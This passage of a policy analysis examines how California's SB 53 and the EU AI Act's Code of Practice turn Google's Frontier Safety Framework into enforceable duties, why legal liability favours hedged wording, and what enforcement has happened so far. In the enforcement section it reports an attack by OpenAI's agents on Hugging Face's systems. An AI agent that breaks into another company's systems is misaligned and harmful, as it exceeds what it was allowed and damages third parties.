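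Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion, so the EU penalty is a much stronger deterrent than California's. Fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the Code as such, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

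### How a duty to comply rewards soft wording

Under SB 53, the legal force of a commitment in Google's framework depends on its wording. A company that writes "we will test" has to test, and one that writes "only after a review" has to hold the review first. But a company that writes "we may test" complies whether or not it tests, and it can ignore its own recommendations without breaking a rule.

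Penalties for breaking a framework give the lawyers who draft its next version a good reason to write "may" instead of "will". Suppose two companies each release ten models. One has written that it will test every model before release but tests only nine, so it has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The other tests only five, which is much less careful, but it has kept to its text because it wrote that it "may" test its models.

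Three clauses in version 3.1 show how far this incentive goes and where the laws limit it.

The law adds the most to the clause on testing new models. Google writes that "we conduct" a capability assessment "prior to" a new frontier model's first external deployment. A legal duty to comply with the framework mostly removes the doubt about whether the present tense is a promise, because Google can't comply with a description of its testing without doing the tests. If it released a new model untested, and the exception for low-risk releases didn't apply, it would probably violate SB 53. It would also have to publish a transparency report without the assessment that its framework describes.

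The exception would then become the main point of dispute. It depends on the size and privacy of a release, whereas SB 53's reporting duty depends on the release's purpose. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders, and the framework's exception considers whether that group was restricted. SB 53 considers whether the group received the model mainly to use it or to evaluate it. If they received it mainly to use, Google had to publish its summaries by the time it gave them the model, in a model card or elsewhere. The safety post by Dragan and Popa came 13 days after the announcement, so it would not have met that deadline by itself.

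SB 53 adds almost no force to the recommended security level, because Google can still "otherwise assess" that a lower level is adequate. To show a breach, the Attorney General would probably have to prove that Google had neither reached the level nor made an assessment. SB 53 requires Google to describe its security practices but doesn't set a minimum level. The EU's Code does set a standard, though a general one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises it as saying that signatories "will implement adequate cybersecurity protection" throughout a model's lifecycle. The standard applies whatever verb signatories use in their own frameworks.

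In its Deep Think model card, Google claimed to have met the "required" security level. If it repeated that claim and the claim was false, it could also be liable for a misleading statement about compliance.

In the third clause, Google says it aims to tell governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk. SB 53 makes an "aim" only slightly easier to enforce.

But both laws require some disclosures whatever Google aims to do. Under SB 53, Google must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the Code report to the AI Office on each model before releasing it in the EU. Google's aim still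 matters for models it has neither released nor used in a way that triggers a report, but these are a small part of what the clause originally covered.

### How strong the incentive is

These minimum requirements are the best answer to the claim that the law rewards hedging. SB 53 tests whether Google did what it wrote and also requires it to cover certain subjects and publish certain results, while the EU rules test whether what Google does is good enough. A company that hedged every sentence might do well on SB 53's test but would struggle to call its framework state of the art under the EU rules.

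SB 53 contains two further limits on soft wording. A company must "implement" its framework, not only comply with it, so a company that listed many measures it "may" take and never took any would be vulnerable. A company that softens a clause must also publish a justification if the change is material. Soft wording is therefore easier to include in the first version than to add later, though the rule works only if somebody enforces it against changes that a company leaves out of its own list of changes.

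Google's edits in version 3.1 suggest that it responded to both pressures. It tightened the wording on tests before release, acceptance criteria and misalignment, where the EU rules already imposed requirements. It loosened its commitment to a yearly update, which had gone further than either law, and the condition for reassessing improved models, where it may have seen more room for judgement. This pattern fits a company that makes firm promises where the law leaves it little choice and keeps its freedom elsewhere. But there are only a handful of edits, and Google could have had technical reasons for each.

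California's small penalty weakens the incentive to hedge commitments as well as the incentive to comply with the law. A company worth trillions of dollars wouldn't rewrite its safety policy just to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might do so to avoid an investigation or a headline about breaking a safety law.

Google uses one document as both its voluntary policy and its compliance document, so each word matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep more ambitious language in a voluntary policy and put only what they are sure of in a separate compliance document. The GovAI post tentatively welcomes Google's decision to combine the two. That seems right for readers, who have one text to check and can expect the law to apply to it. The disadvantage is that Google risks a penalty if it tries out an ambitious promise and fails to keep it.

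So far, the new rules have not produced strong frameworks across the industry. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Google and four other companies had published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but that the documents "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Aspirational statements in deception and securities law

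Older American laws also treat firm and soft wording differently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. "We conduct an assessment before release" could be such a claim if false, because it states a fact, while "We aim to share information" would be much harder to challenge.

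Investors can sue over false statements that matter to a company's value, but courts usually reject suits based on aspirations. A leading case is *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, decided in 2017 by the federal appeals court that covers California. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethics code, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards. The share price fell and shareholders sued. The court upheld the dismissal of their case because an ethics code describes how people should behave and is not a claim that they always do. It also thought that publishing a code that regulations required would hardly have swayed investors.

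Google could make a similar defence of much of its framework in a securities case. The defence would work less well for a specific statement, such as one that Google had tested a particular model before release. It would also help little under SB 53, which makes complying with the framework a duty in itself, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that an investor or customer relied on the framework.

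### Enforcement so far

No enforcement action, formal complaint to a regulator or official inquiry over Google's Frontier Safety Framework has come to light. The closest is the campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It was a public complaint about the Seoul commitments, not a legal filing, and it came before either law could be enforced.

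The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and called the relevant wording in its framework "ambiguous". Companies have an incentive to keep such wording ambiguous, because clearer wording would remove a possible defence, and they have the same incentive to write "may".

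The state has since become more active. On 29 September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into cybersecurity incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, but it mentions neither Google nor SB 53. Bonta's office is also building its own AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

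The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require injury or catastrophic harm, so a model can break into another company's systems without triggering a report. But the duty to follow a framework doesn't depend on such an incident, so Google could be liable for omitting a safeguard it had promised even if nobody was hurt.

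At the federal level, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026). No public report connects the inquiry to Google's framework.

The lack of cases against Google doesn't show that it has complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees who report a violation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A Google tester who knew that a model had been released without its assessment could report this to the Attorney General and cite a clear sentence in the framework.
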